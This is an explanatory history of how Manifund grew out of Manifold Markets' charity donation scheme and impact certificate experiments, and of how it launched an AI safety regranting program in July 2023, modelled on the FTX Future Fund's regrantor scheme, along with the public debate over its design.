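# The founding and 2023 launch of Manifund's AI safety regranting program

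## How a prediction-market company came to run a charity that makes grants

Manifund is a small US charity with a website where people propose projects and others fund them. In July 2023 its founders, Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg, launched a regranting program, in which a donor gives budgets to chosen individuals ("regrantors") who decide what to fund, subject to a light check. In its launch announcement, Manifund promised about $2 million over six months, with 14 regrantors holding between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Most of the money went to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm.

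The people involved mostly came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many also hold some version of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future, for instance from catastrophic risks, is a leading moral priority. These views explain the choice of causes, but the organization's origin has more to do with a website for betting play money.

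### Manifold Markets and its play money

Chen founded Manifold Markets in December 2021 with the brothers James and Stephen Grugett, using a grant from the blog Astral Codex Ten. The company runs a prediction market, a site where people trade shares in the outcomes of future events. A "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so traders can read its price as a probability. Manifold's FAQ gives the example of a market at 50%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 60% can buy shares at 0.50 and expect to gain 0.10 on each. Buying pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is too high can profit by betting the other way. People trade in mana, a currency they can't turn back into cash, and new users got 500 mana free at the time of that FAQ. According to Manifold Markets' launch announcement, the site differed from older ones because anyone could create a market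 and judge the outcome personally, even on a question like "Will I enjoy moving to Miami".

Play money let people start trading without a credit card. It also let the company avoid regulation by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator that had shut down earlier real-money sites such as Intrade. But Manifold Markets said one of the most common criticisms it heard was that people had no reason to care about trading a fake currency. Scott Alexander offered one answer in *Play Money And Reputation Systems*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that play money works as a reputation system, because the amount people hold is a rough measure of how well they forecast. In spring 2022, to give users a firmer reason to care, the company began letting them convert mana, its play money, into donations. The rate was 100 mana to one US dollar, and users could choose from more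 than 30 charities.

Austin Chen and Sam Harsimony, the blogger who had come up with the scheme, explained the reasoning in *Predicting for Good* (Austin and harsimony, 2022). Prediction markets work best when people stake something they value. If all winnings must go to charity, no money returns to the bettor, which Chen and Harsimony thought made the arrangement consistent with financial regulation. The post was also an application to the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the foundation attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund approved $500,000 around April 2022.

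Manifold Markets was a for-profit company, though, and its users couldn't deduct their donations from their taxes. So the company set up a separate nonprofit, Manifold for Charity, with 501(c)(3) status, which makes a charity tax-exempt and donations to it deductible under US law. A public directory lists October 2022 as the date it was established. Siviq, a site that compiles charities' tax filings, lists $0.50 million in revenue and $0.04 million in expenses for that year.

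The donation program stayed small. Misha Yagudin, a forecaster who commented on the original application, had predicted roughly why, arguing that a market that pays out only in donations attracts people who were going to donate anyway, so it mostly moves money from one unusual donor to another. Chen conceded part of this and hoped to draw in charitable money from outside EA over time. The application had set a goal of $1 million a year in user donations, or about $83,000 a month. Manifold (2023) reported a median month of well below $5,000 when it announced a cap of $10,000 a month from January 2024. The program did better on another goal, which was that users would be "vocally upset" if it stopped. According to Manifund's review of 2023, many users were vocally unhappy when the payment processor Stripe asked the company to discontinue the donations. Manifund still rated the program 4 out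 of 10 in that review, but by then the program had produced a working legal charity.

### Impact certificates

In the same application's box for other ideas, Chen and Harsimony had written that they would like to build impact certificates. An impact certificate is a share in a charitable project that pays out if a funder later awards the project a prize. The idea was older than Manifold, and its advocates included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace. In a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called it "a VC ecosystem for charity".

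Manifund's *Impact certificates* explains the mechanism with an invented case. A research team wants $5,000 to build a model that forecasts pandemics. An investor, Ivan, puts in $3,000 at a valuation of $6,000, which buys him half the shares, and other investors supply the rest of the money. The team builds the model, and three months later it has proved useful to hospitals. A foundation decides the project was worth $18,000 and offers to buy all the shares for that amount. Ivan's half brings him $9,000, a profit of $6,000. If the model had been useless, no foundation would have wanted the shares and Ivan would have lost his $3,000.

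An auction sets the opening price. Suppose the same team draws four bids: $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000. The site ranks them from the highest valuation down. The first three add up to $6,000, enough to buy the whole project at a valuation of $6,000, so those three bidders all buy at that valuation and the fourth gets nothing. If the bids together can't meet the team's minimum, nobody pays and the project doesn't go ahead.

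Paying for finished work appeals to foundations because they only have to recognize what worked, while private investors predict what will work and bear the losses. But this requires founders, investors and a willing funder all at once, and most donors think of giving as something that happens before the work. Another concern is that a project that could have done great harm but happened to do good looks afterwards as if it deserves a prize, even though its investors would not have borne the harm if it had gone badly.

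### Two trials

Alexander had run a round of ordinary grants through his blog, and in 2022 he hoped to use certificates for the next one. In *What happened to impact markets*, Chen guesses that Alexander hated picking winners and wanted to be rid of the responsibility. Alexander decided to run a cheaper trial first and asked Manifold to build a site for it. The subject would be forecasting, which he felt able to judge and thought less dangerous than AI or biotechnology.

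Manifold's existing staff were busy. Chen had seen Weinberg's programming on other projects, including openbook.fyi, and offered her a six-week consulting contract. He first checked with Alexander and the nonprofit's board of advisors, because hiring her posed a potential conflict of interest. Chen and Weinberg had a first version of manifund.org running within two weeks. Her contract was renewed and then became a full-time job.

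Accounts of when Manifund began differ because they refer to different events. The legal entity dates from 2022, when it existed to pass on mana donations. In an application for funding from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, Manifund gave its start as January 2023, when work on the website began. In another application it gave February, when the first version shipped. Chen recalled in a comment under the July announcement that Alexander's request came "around February", which is hard to reconcile with a January start unless Chen was being approximate.

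Astral Codex Ten published *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* on 24 February 2023. Alexander committed $20,000 of his own money, which came from readers and subscribers. None of it came from FTX, which had collapsed the previous November. What remained of Manifold's FTX grant was being held in an account until a decision was made about it. Only accredited investors could buy shares, which under US law meant people with a net worth above $1 million or an income above $200,000 a year. This restriction was based on legal advice the Future Fund had obtained, and Alexander admitted he had limited confidence in it because he thought the lawyers had worked for FTX.

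Under the announced rules, investors could lose money even on a good project. Alexander would spend three times the total invested or $20,000, whichever was less, and divide it in proportion to what each project was worth. In his example, three projects raise $5,000 each, and the judges value them at $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000. The payments are $14,000, $4,000 and $2,000. An investor in the second project would lose a fifth of the stake, even though the judges valued the project at four times what it cost.

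The projects had until September, and Astral Codex Ten published *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* in October. Manifund's annual review describes the round as 20 projects sharing a $30,000 prize pool. Alexander counted 18 funded projects and about $31,000 in payments, and Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* also uses his figures, so 18 is probably the exact number. Five judges valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median. At those prices, only a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland made money for its investor. It had sold all its shares for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. Alexander and Chen then deliberately overpaid for two others they especially liked, bringing the number of winners to three.

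Investors had put in $33,220 for work that the judges valued at between $21,125 and $31,125. Alexander was more troubled by which projects they had funded. The best-funded project, at $8,000, subsidized betting on Polymarket, a real-money prediction site, and the judges struggled to see why anyone needed the subsidy. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style page of market forecasts whose creator had asked for a valuation of $20,000. He built it anyway with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000.

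Devansh Mehta was building an impact market for investigative journalism in India but hadn't finished by the deadline. The judges had to guess how the project would turn out, which certificates are supposed to spare funders from doing. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between taking the $1,000 now and holding the shares for a later sale at up to $10,000.

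He gave the trial 4 out of 10. A comment under Astral Codex Ten's results, apparently from Chen, suggested 6, and Manifund gave it 7 in its review, on the grounds that the whole process from proposal to prize had worked. These scores measure different things. The software and payments worked, but investors did badly at picking projects that the final buyer would want. However, a market of 18 tiny projects with one buyer and a fixed sale date is weak evidence of how well investors can pick.

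The second trial started before the first had produced any results. Open Philanthropy was offering $225,000 in prizes for essays on the risks and timing of advanced AI. In *Manifund x AI Worldviews*, Austin and Weinberg (2023) invited entrants to sell a share of their possible winnings. If Alice sells Bob 20% of her essay for $1,000 and then wins $25,000, she owes him $5,000 and keeps $20,000 of the prize. If she wins nothing, she still keeps Bob's $1,000. Manifund offered $50 for 5% of any good-faith entry.

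Few entrants took up the scheme. Jason Schukraft, the contest's organizer, allowed it, but Manifund had approached him too late for an official partnership and had to write to the essayists one by one. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 submissions. Manifund's page for the round lists 12 essays, seven of which are still in a Manifund holding account because their authors never claimed them. None of the other five won a prize. Manifund scored the attempt 2 out of 10. In its review, it doubted that essays suit certificates at all, since investors arrive after the work is done and their money can't help produce it. The experiment cost little because the site already existed.

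### What could be reused

By late spring 2023, Chen and Weinberg had no evidence yet on whether impact certificates worked, and one of their efforts was flopping. But they had a website that could publish proposals, host debate in the comments and record who had paid what. They also had a 501(c)(3) charity that could take deductible donations, and a process for paying the people who ran projects. To get around the accreditation rule for the essay round, Weinberg had announced that anyone could put money into an account on the site. The money counted as a donation, and the account holder could invest it in certificates and eventually give it to charity, but never withdraw it. This change mattered later because regrantors hold a very similar kind of balance, which they can direct but not keep.

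The staff was about one and a half people, with Weinberg full-time and Chen splitting his weeks between Manifund and Manifold. They had time to spare because there was nothing to judge until the forecasting projects ended in September. In May, they were introduced to an anonymous donor who wanted to fund regranting.

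## The FTX Future Fund's regrantor scheme, 2022

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the FTX Future Fund until its collapse, made that introduction. Chen recalls in *What happened to impact markets* that Aschenbrenner asked whether Manifund would organize regranting in the fund's style. Aschenbrenner thought regranting was the Future Fund's best invention, and Chen and Weinberg agreed.

The fund had opened on 28 February 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) said they planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle spend $1 billion. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who had gone into trading to give away what he earned. The team had four members: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of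 effective altruism. Four people couldn't look closely at hundreds of projects, and their main goal for the first year was to test ways of giving that could grow without taking much of their time. These included regranting and an open call, which let anyone apply.

### How the scheme worked

Each regrantor received a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, most near the bottom of that range. The budget expired after about six months. Regrantors found projects, dealt with the people running them and judged the work themselves, then sent the fund a recommendation. Staff could refuse any recommendation, and checked each one for possible harm, conflicts of interest, effects on the EA community and consistency with the fund's charitable status. Unless they found a problem, they approved it, usually within 72 hours, and the fund paid the grantee directly.

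The FTX Future Fund told the people it invited to become regrantors that large funders don't always hear about the best opportunities, while someone working in a field may know which student is talented or which small project is short of money. The fund wanted people whose ideas it would probably miss, and expected to give no budget to many of the effective altruists it most admired. It was also less likely to approve grants to organizations that EA funders already supported.

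In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) describe a case that went as they had hoped. A regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. Leach also had an offer from a law firm and had to decide soon. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted the grant.

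The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later put its own money into projects they had started, and regrantors who did well could have their budgets refilled. Pay for volume and an expiry date both encourage people to spend. The quality component and the staff check encouraged restraint, but nobody could judge a grant's quality well within six months.

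About 20 people joined a pilot in late February, and in April the fund expanded the scheme to more than 100. It also signed up more than 50 "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could use a short form and got some deference from the staff. The fund decided partly at random who joined which program, which let it compare versions and helped avoid quarrels over who had been chosen. Parker Whitfill, commenting on the June update, pointed out that choosing grantmakers at random also lets a funder test years later which kinds make better grants, provided it also evaluates the applications it turned down.

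The fund didn't publish the regrantors' names. When a reader asked for a list, Jeff Kaufman guessed that applicants would overwhelm anyone on it. Ryan Carey thought a public list would make the system easy to game, and a commenter called Gavin worried that regrantors would start to suspect everyone they met of wanting money. Gavin also recognized that secrecy led to favoritism with little accountability. The open call had offset this by letting strangers apply, but by June the team had no plans to run another in the next few months.

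In an April 2022 comment on *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, Stefan Schubert raised another weakness of decentralized funding, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, the most mistaken of them may decide for everyone. Suppose ten people could each fund a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them funds it. The staff check was the scheme's protection against this. In June the team reported that few recommendations had looked harmful or inappropriate, and admitted that it may have missed some worthwhile grants by being cautious.

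### Results to June 2022

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, through regranting, the open call and the staff's own choices.

| | Regranting | Open call | Chosen by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total value | $31M | $26–27M | $73M |
| Under $50,000 | 110 ($2M) | 6 (under $1M) | 3 (under $1M) |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 ($7M) | 49 ($12M) | 6 ($2M) |
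| $500,000 or more | 11 ($23M) | 14 ($15M) | 16 ($71M) |

The fund had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, who had used less than a third of it, though the expanded program was only about ten weeks old. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants. A few had spent their entire budgets and received more.

About two-thirds of the regrants were under $50,000, and many of these went to people who were learning a field or changing careers. More than 20 paid promising university students $3,000 to $20,000 for summer study or research, mostly in AI safety. Small grants like these fit the argument about local knowledge, because a large funder would rarely hear of the recipients. But the small grants totaled only about $2 million. Nearly three-quarters of the money went into 11 large grants and investments, including $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant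 called Elicit, and $2 million to launch a forecasting organization, the Swift Centre. AI was the largest area by number and value, with 60 grants worth $11 million.

Beckstead and colleagues were more excited about regranting than about anything else they had tried. They believed they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects, and thought the projects were about as good as those they funded in other ways. They estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion much extra weight. This estimate is some reassurance that the money wasn't wasted, but it also suggests that regrantors helped mainly by finding projects. There is less evidence that they judged projects better than the staff could.

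The open call had been more work. It drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Most were easy to reject, but first reviewers thought 20% deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund supported only 18% of those. The team spent much of its time arguing over borderline cases. It had hoped to attract founders from outside the movement, but most of the interesting applications came from people already in the field or in EA. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for outsiders with full-time jobs to develop a plan, which would make the call a poor test of whether such founders could be attracted.

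Regranting took less than half as much of the team's time per dollar granted as the open call, not counting the hours that more than 100 regrantors put in. Owen Cotton-Barratt noted in the comments that a fair comparison would be hard in any case, since an open call takes more of the applicants' time and an applicant's hour shouldn't count the same as a grantmaker's.

The people reporting these results had designed the program, and they were writing a few months after it began, before most grantees had produced much. They marked several findings "too early to tell". They planned to review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically after the trial ended in the autumn, but by November the fund had no money left.

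### The collapse

The whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, as Reynolds (2022) reported the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund probably could not honor many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him a year later.

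One of these was $158,000 for Korbinian Kettnaker, who had started a PhD at Cambridge that October. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reports that the money hadn't arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until the end of January to find other funding, and he left on 1 February. Grantees who had already received their money feared having to give it back. US bankruptcy courts can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a filing. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, and that FTX had two years to file claims. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand.

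After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees with career transitions, and made separate grants to organizations. Many people also turned to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports individuals and small projects and relied mostly on part-time managers. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's departing chair, Asya Bergal (2023), wrote that the collapse had brought more applications and made each decision harder, because less money was available overall. At least one manager was also busy dealing with the aftermath.

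The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. Its mean over its whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited very long. These figures don't isolate the effect of FTX, because the fund was already growing fast. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, after Bergal replaced fixed rounds with applications at any time. But she judged that the fund had become significantly less reliable, especially in the eight months after FTX's collapse. In 2023 the fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard, because it didn't know how much money it would have. One person who applied in late April reported hearing nothing for four months despite sending two emails.

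### Why the idea survived

FTX's fraud left a smaller pool of money and slower decisions, which made a quick route to small grants more attractive. It had little bearing on whether regranting was a good way to choose projects. Regranting also suited people who didn't want to sit on a committee. Bergal had trouble hiring managers for the LTFF, who had to spend several hours a week evaluating whatever came in. Regrantors could work whenever they liked, and only on grants that seemed exciting. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, had left the LTFF and later became a regrantor at Manifund. Bergal mentioned turning the LTFF into a collection of independent regrantors, though she didn't expect to push for it in her remaining time there.

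MacAskill (2023) made the best-known public case for regranting in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*. He estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied around 70% of the funding for building the EA movement, so a project that needed $1 million a year or more probably had to convince that one funder. His proposed remedies included restarting a regranting program, funded by Open Philanthropy or another major donor, to give more people power over funding decisions.

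He argued more broadly that people close to a problem know more about it, that competition improves organizations, and that a movement led by a few early thinkers can get stuck with their mistakes. Above all, he doubted that anyone could centralize EA much further, because no central body could enforce its plans. But he also thought a centralized movement could deal better with bad actors, and could decentralize later more easily than a decentralized one could centralize. He expected centralization to produce fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones, and he favored decentralizing, though he called himself "very unsure".

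Manifund cited both MacAskill's post and the Future Fund's June update when it launched its own program. MacAskill, like Aschenbrenner, had helped run the original scheme, so neither source was independent evidence. Regranting also lets more people decide on grants without adding new sources of money. More than 100 regrantors had depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune, and their program ended with it. MacAskill listed finding more large donors as a separate step.

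### Manifold's own FTX money

Manifold had received money from the Future Fund twice, the first time through a regrant. In March 2022 Linchuan Zhang, a regrantor who had earlier reviewed Manifold's application to the LTFF, offered to lead the company's first investment round. As Chen later described it, Zhang proposed $250,000 at a valuation cap of $10 million, plus $750,000 if Manifold raised the same amount elsewhere. The cap meant the $250,000 would convert into shares at a company valuation of no more than $10 million, even if later investors valued it higher. Alameda received equity in Manifold Markets in return for the full $1 million. The investment was among the largest regrants in the June update.

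The second payment was the $500,000 for the donation program. Manifold Markets had asked for $1 million to $2 million, with a minimum of $500,000. According to Chen, the company created the nonprofit that ran regranting in 2023 partly because it needed one to receive this FTX grant.

In July 2023 someone asked whether FTX money funded the new regranting budgets. Chen replied that the nonprofit had received three main donations: $1.5 million from the anonymous donor for regrants, about $400,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, and the $500,000 from FTX. Manifund intended to pay for regrants from the first two. It had spent about $120,000 of the FTX grant on the donation program, which was still running, and the rest was "in a bit of limbo". Chen called the ethical questions "somewhat thorny" and hoped to avoid them by raising money elsewhere, but he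 didn't rule out using the remainder for something else.

It is unclear what happened to the remaining $380,000 or so. *What happened to impact markets*, written years later, mentions the original grant but no repayment and no claim by the FTX estate. If the fund paid promptly after approving the grant in spring 2022, the money arrived well before the 90-day period began in mid-August. That didn't remove all pressure to repay, since Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that housed many EA organizations, agreed to return what it had received from FTX throughout 2022. The British charity's part of that settlement was $4,246,503, according to the UK charity regulator's account quoted in *habryka's quick takes*. Alameda's stake in Manifold Markets was different, because the estate could presumably keep or sell it without asking the company for money back.

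## The July 2023 launch: design, money and objections

The anonymous donor, whom Manifund calls "D", liked how the Future Fund had organized regranting and wanted to do the same with regrantors D chose, spending $1.5 million over 2023. Manifund already had a website and a charity, and its year-end review gives several other reasons for taking this on. Manifold had itself received a regrant. The founders also still considered impact certificate rounds their most exciting project and hoped that regrantors and grantees would later take part in them.

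### Two groups of regrantors

D picked five people and gave each a budget of up to about $400,000. Evan Hubinger did safety research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Tristan Hume worked there on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety and Adam Gleave ran FAR AI, both nonprofits. The fifth was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had introduced D to Manifund.

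The Future Fund had looked for regrantors whose ideas its staff would probably miss. D chose people closer to the center of the field. Gleave had been a manager at the LTFF and Aschenbrenner had worked at the Future Fund, so two of the five had already helped decide what large funders supported.

Chen and Weinberg thought five people were too few to produce much discussion or a wide range of grants. They chose a larger group themselves, with budgets of about $50,000 each, favoring less conventional candidates, many with little or no record of making grants. They called this "hits-based delegating" because a few excellent regrantors could make up for several disappointing ones. Manifund's list includes Gavriel Kleinwaks, who worked on biosecurity at the nonprofit 1Day Sooner, Isaak Freeman, a mathematics student at Berkeley, and Ted Suzman of ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous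 abilities. Marcus Abramovitch, a former professional poker player, is a managing partner at the cryptocurrency trading firm AltX, according to his Manifund profile. Chen and Weinberg also gave themselves budgets.

The money for this group came mostly from a general support grant by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Several SFF recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and an algorithm lets them take turns allocating money based on those estimates. The process favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, which is close to the reasoning behind regranting. The SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $1,241,000 to Manifold for Charity for "General Support of Manifold Markets". In July, Chen said the nonprofit had received only about $400,000 from the SFF. The rest may have gone to the company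 or arrived later, and the fund had warned that some of the listed grants might not go through.

The SFF had announced its choices by 30 April, when Austin (2023) charted them in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The founders didn't meet D until May, so the SFF's recommenders were backing Manifold in general and can't have been judging this regranting program.

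Manifund promised its regrantors more money than it had. Five regrantors had budgets of $400,000 each, a total of $2 million, from a pool of $1.4 million. Eleven had budgets of $50,000 each, a total of $550,000, from a pool of $400,000. The founders expected some of the regrantors they had picked to withdraw or do little, so they set budgets that the pools could cover only if enough money went unspent.

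Manifund's counts of the regrantors differ. The launch announcement gives 14, Manifund's own page for the round gives about 12, and the year-end review gives 16, of whom D chose five. Four people joined after the launch:

- Renan Araujo, who helped start longtermist projects at the research organization Rethink Priorities
- Joel Becker, at that time the most profitable forecaster on Manifold
- Ryan Kidd, co-director of SERI MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers
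- Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster

Adding these four to the 14 would make 18, so the total of 16 implies that two people left. Manifund's *what we're funding (weeks 2-4)* reports that one of them, a regrantor using the pseudonym Qualy the Lightbulb, withdrew for personal reasons. The review mentions withdrawals but doesn't name anyone.

### How a grant moved through the system

One of the first grants gave Matthew Farrugia-Roberts $10,500 to write introductory material on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that some safety researchers use to study how neural networks learn. D had donated to Manifold for Charity and assigned part of the money to Gleave, who had mentored Farrugia-Roberts and still worked with him. Gleave decided to fund the project, explaining on the site that interest in the theory had grown quickly, that good introductions would save researchers time,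 and that Farrugia-Roberts had studied the theory for his master's thesis and had taught extensively.

Manifund's staff then had to check that the grant was legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. Once they approved it, the money moved into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient could withdraw it to spend on the project. Manifund expected most regrants to begin with a conversation, which Gleave and Farrugia-Roberts could easily have, and to take less than two weeks from there. People who didn't know a regrantor could post a proposal for regrantors or ordinary donors to fund, much as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The announcement suggested requests of between $1,000 and $200,000.

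Manifund may veto a grant for any reason, but it promises to "strongly defer" to the regrantor's judgment. Charities and individuals are eligible, as are companies that pass further checks. Regrantors may fund their own projects, although Manifund looks at those more closely. US law forbids a 501(c)(3) from supporting political campaigns, which raised questions about an early proposal by Holly Elmore to organize people in favor of a moratorium on frontier AI development. In mid-July Manifund was still working out how much of this it could fund, and Elmore had opened a separate GoFundMe page for individual donors.

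The Future Fund's staff had checked specifically for possible harm and for effects on the EA community. Manifund's published criteria include neither, although it can veto a grant on either ground. With a staff of one and a half, Manifund relied more on the public to notice bad grants.

### What Manifund changed

Manifund let anyone donate to a regrantor's budget, whereas all the money in the Future Fund's scheme came from one source. The founders had found it hard to decide where to give as longtermist donors, because the field had no equivalent of GiveWell, which publishes detailed research on global health charities. A donor who couldn't judge an AI safety project might still know someone who could. Donors could also raise the budgets of regrantors who did well, and within a month Manifund had given Hubinger and Abramovitch another $50,000 each for the grants they had initiated.

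The other large change was that Manifund published each grant's regrantor, recipient, amount and project description, along with the regrantor's reasons. The Future Fund had kept its regrantors' names private. Manifund's founders wanted outsiders to be able to criticize decisions, and wanted each regrantor to build a record that future donors could inspect.

Manifund's regrantors were volunteers, which left them no financial reason to make hasty grants but also less reason to make any. Chen wrote that the founders had gone "back and forth" about paying them by the grant, by the hour or by a percentage. He suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives and looked bad, and he preferred to launch first and reconsider later.

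Manifund had far less money than the Future Fund, about $2 million. Its announcement says that the Future Fund distributed roughly $100 million over six months, but that seems to be the budget, not the amount spent. Beckstead and colleagues had set aside that much for April to October 2022. By mid-June the regrantors had granted about $31 million, roughly 15 times Manifund's fund. At that pace they would have reached $60 million to $80 million by the end of September, depending on whether the pace is measured from the February pilot or the April expansion.

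### The announcements

Manifund announced the program in early July on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Most of the debate took place on the EA Forum, where the post drew 51 comments. On LessWrong, one commenter asked Manifund to add a regrantor from groups such as the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and acknowledged having a project that such a regrantor might fund. Another asked whether people could list finished work that nobody had paid for. Chen was sympathetic and pointed to a grant for finished work on the Donations List Website.

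Less than 12 hours after the launch, Chen applied for another $500,000 from Lightspeed Grants, a new funding round whose organizers shared his view that EA funding was "overly centralized, opaque, and glacial". He wanted to give budgets to five to 20 "offbeat" people, including some with no connection to EA. About 60% of the money would go to new regrantors, 30% to those who had done well and 10% to running costs. He aimed to move roughly $10 million by the end of the year, in grants that established funders would consider at least comparable to their own. He also thought finding three or four people who became full-time grantmakers might justify the program. Lightspeed rejected the application, and a pitch to Open Philanthropy also failed.

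Manifund's 15 July newsletter, *what we're funding (week 1)*, reported 15 applications to become regrantors. The charity had accepted Araujo and Becker, shortlisted four more people and started a waitlist of candidates it couldn't yet afford.

### The founders' own budgets

An anonymous commenter on the EA Forum objected that Weinberg had a $50,000 budget although she had no record as a grantmaker and was close to Chen. Chen replied that he and Weinberg had married the month before and acknowledged the potential conflict of interest. He said they had budgets mainly to "dogfood" the site, meaning to use their own product to find its faults. He invited readers to judge her by her first two grants and her code.

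Weinberg agreed that the arrangement looked bad. She wrote that she had been uncomfortable with it and had at first told Chen she didn't want a budget. She said no other funder would have hired her as a grantmaker. But she wrote nearly all of the site's code, and making grants had already led her to change the questions regrantors answer in their write-ups, how projects set funding targets, and how the site displayed projects that needed more money. She also argued that her budget would otherwise have sat in a bank account, and that her grants were a better use of the money.

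Her argument about the bank account weakened a week later, when Manifund had promising candidates but no money for them. Chen had mentioned that she might pass part of her remaining budget to another regrantor.

Other readers accepted that the founders should test the site but questioned the amount. One asked whether $50 or fake money would do. Linchuan Zhang, the former Future Fund regrantor who had backed Manifold, answered that nobody learns to make consequential decisions with $50. Zhang added that applicants will willingly answer questions from someone with $50,000 to give, but are doing a favor if they answer someone who is only testing software. Zhang was more sympathetic to a budget of $5,000 or $10,000. Chen disagreed, arguing that $10,000 pays for a month or two of someone's salary and so amounts to a single grant.

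Another commenter suggested making every grant a fifth as large, and thought $10,000 might be a good trial for would-be grantmakers in general. The same person asked what it meant for Manifold, a site built on play money, if people didn't behave realistically without real stakes. Chen's own grants are evidence against his estimate. In the next few weeks he gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, then a game about AI safety, and $500 each to two other projects. Weinberg's grant to the Donations List Website was also $2,500. The founders could have tested much of the site with $10,000 each, though they couldn't have made large grants.

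Some readers cared more about who had chosen the regrantors. The announcement said "we chose regrantors", and a commenter thought the founders should not have chosen themselves. Chen explained that D had nominated the people with $400,000 budgets and Manifund had picked the rest. He also said that staff at other EA funders normally make the grants, and that the program was partly meant to let people without experience build a record while the stakes were small. He said he might even prefer such people, because senior grantmakers can usually find money elsewhere.

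A commenter named Elizabeth wasn't fully satisfied, but thought D was the person with standing to object. Weinberg said she and Chen had told D in advance. But the smaller budgets came mostly from the SFF's grant, and the founders' two budgets equaled a quarter of the $400,000 pool. If anyone had standing, it was probably the donors behind the SFF, whose general support grant left the choice to Manifold.

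### Bay Area networks

A commenter named Gideon argued that the choice of regrantors undermined the case for regranting, which is that regrantors find projects central funders miss. Regrantors who know the same people, he argued, will find the same projects. He saw nobody from Africa or Latin America and few people from Asia. He asked for more women, more people from the humanities and perhaps a skeptic of longtermism.

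The founders largely agreed. They described the group as extremely centered on the United States and the San Francisco Bay Area, and regretted that it had few people from Britain, the other main center of EA. The founders lived in San Francisco and had recruited people they knew. Another reader defended this approach as normal for a new project, arguing that an anonymized application process would have taken time the founders didn't have.

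One regrantor replied to Gideon that he lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what he funded. He thought Manifund should look for people who knew of different opportunities and had different approaches to longtermism, and that it had done fairly well. His reply shows that where someone lives is a poor guide to what they know, but it doesn't resolve the worry about shared networks, because the range of projects stays narrow if someone in Latin America funds the same ones as someone in Berkeley.

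Araujo's appointment addressed the problem more directly. Manifund cited his network across Southeast Asia, India and South America as a way to find projects that other grantmakers might miss. Becker's case is less clear, because Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* names him when describing "less connected" people who did well, while the July 2023 newsletter had introduced him as having extensive EA connections. *Regranting in 2026* also notes that he later joined METR, formerly ARC Evals.

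### Privacy

Ozzie Gooen, who had made grants for the LTFF, welcomed the program but thought some information should be visible only to donors, giving the example of a grant for medical expenses. Chen answered that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private, except for dangerous knowledge such as how to build a bomb. He added that openness had served Manifold well and that Manifund was small enough that applicants could go elsewhere. He saw about a 30% chance that Manifund would change its policy within a year.

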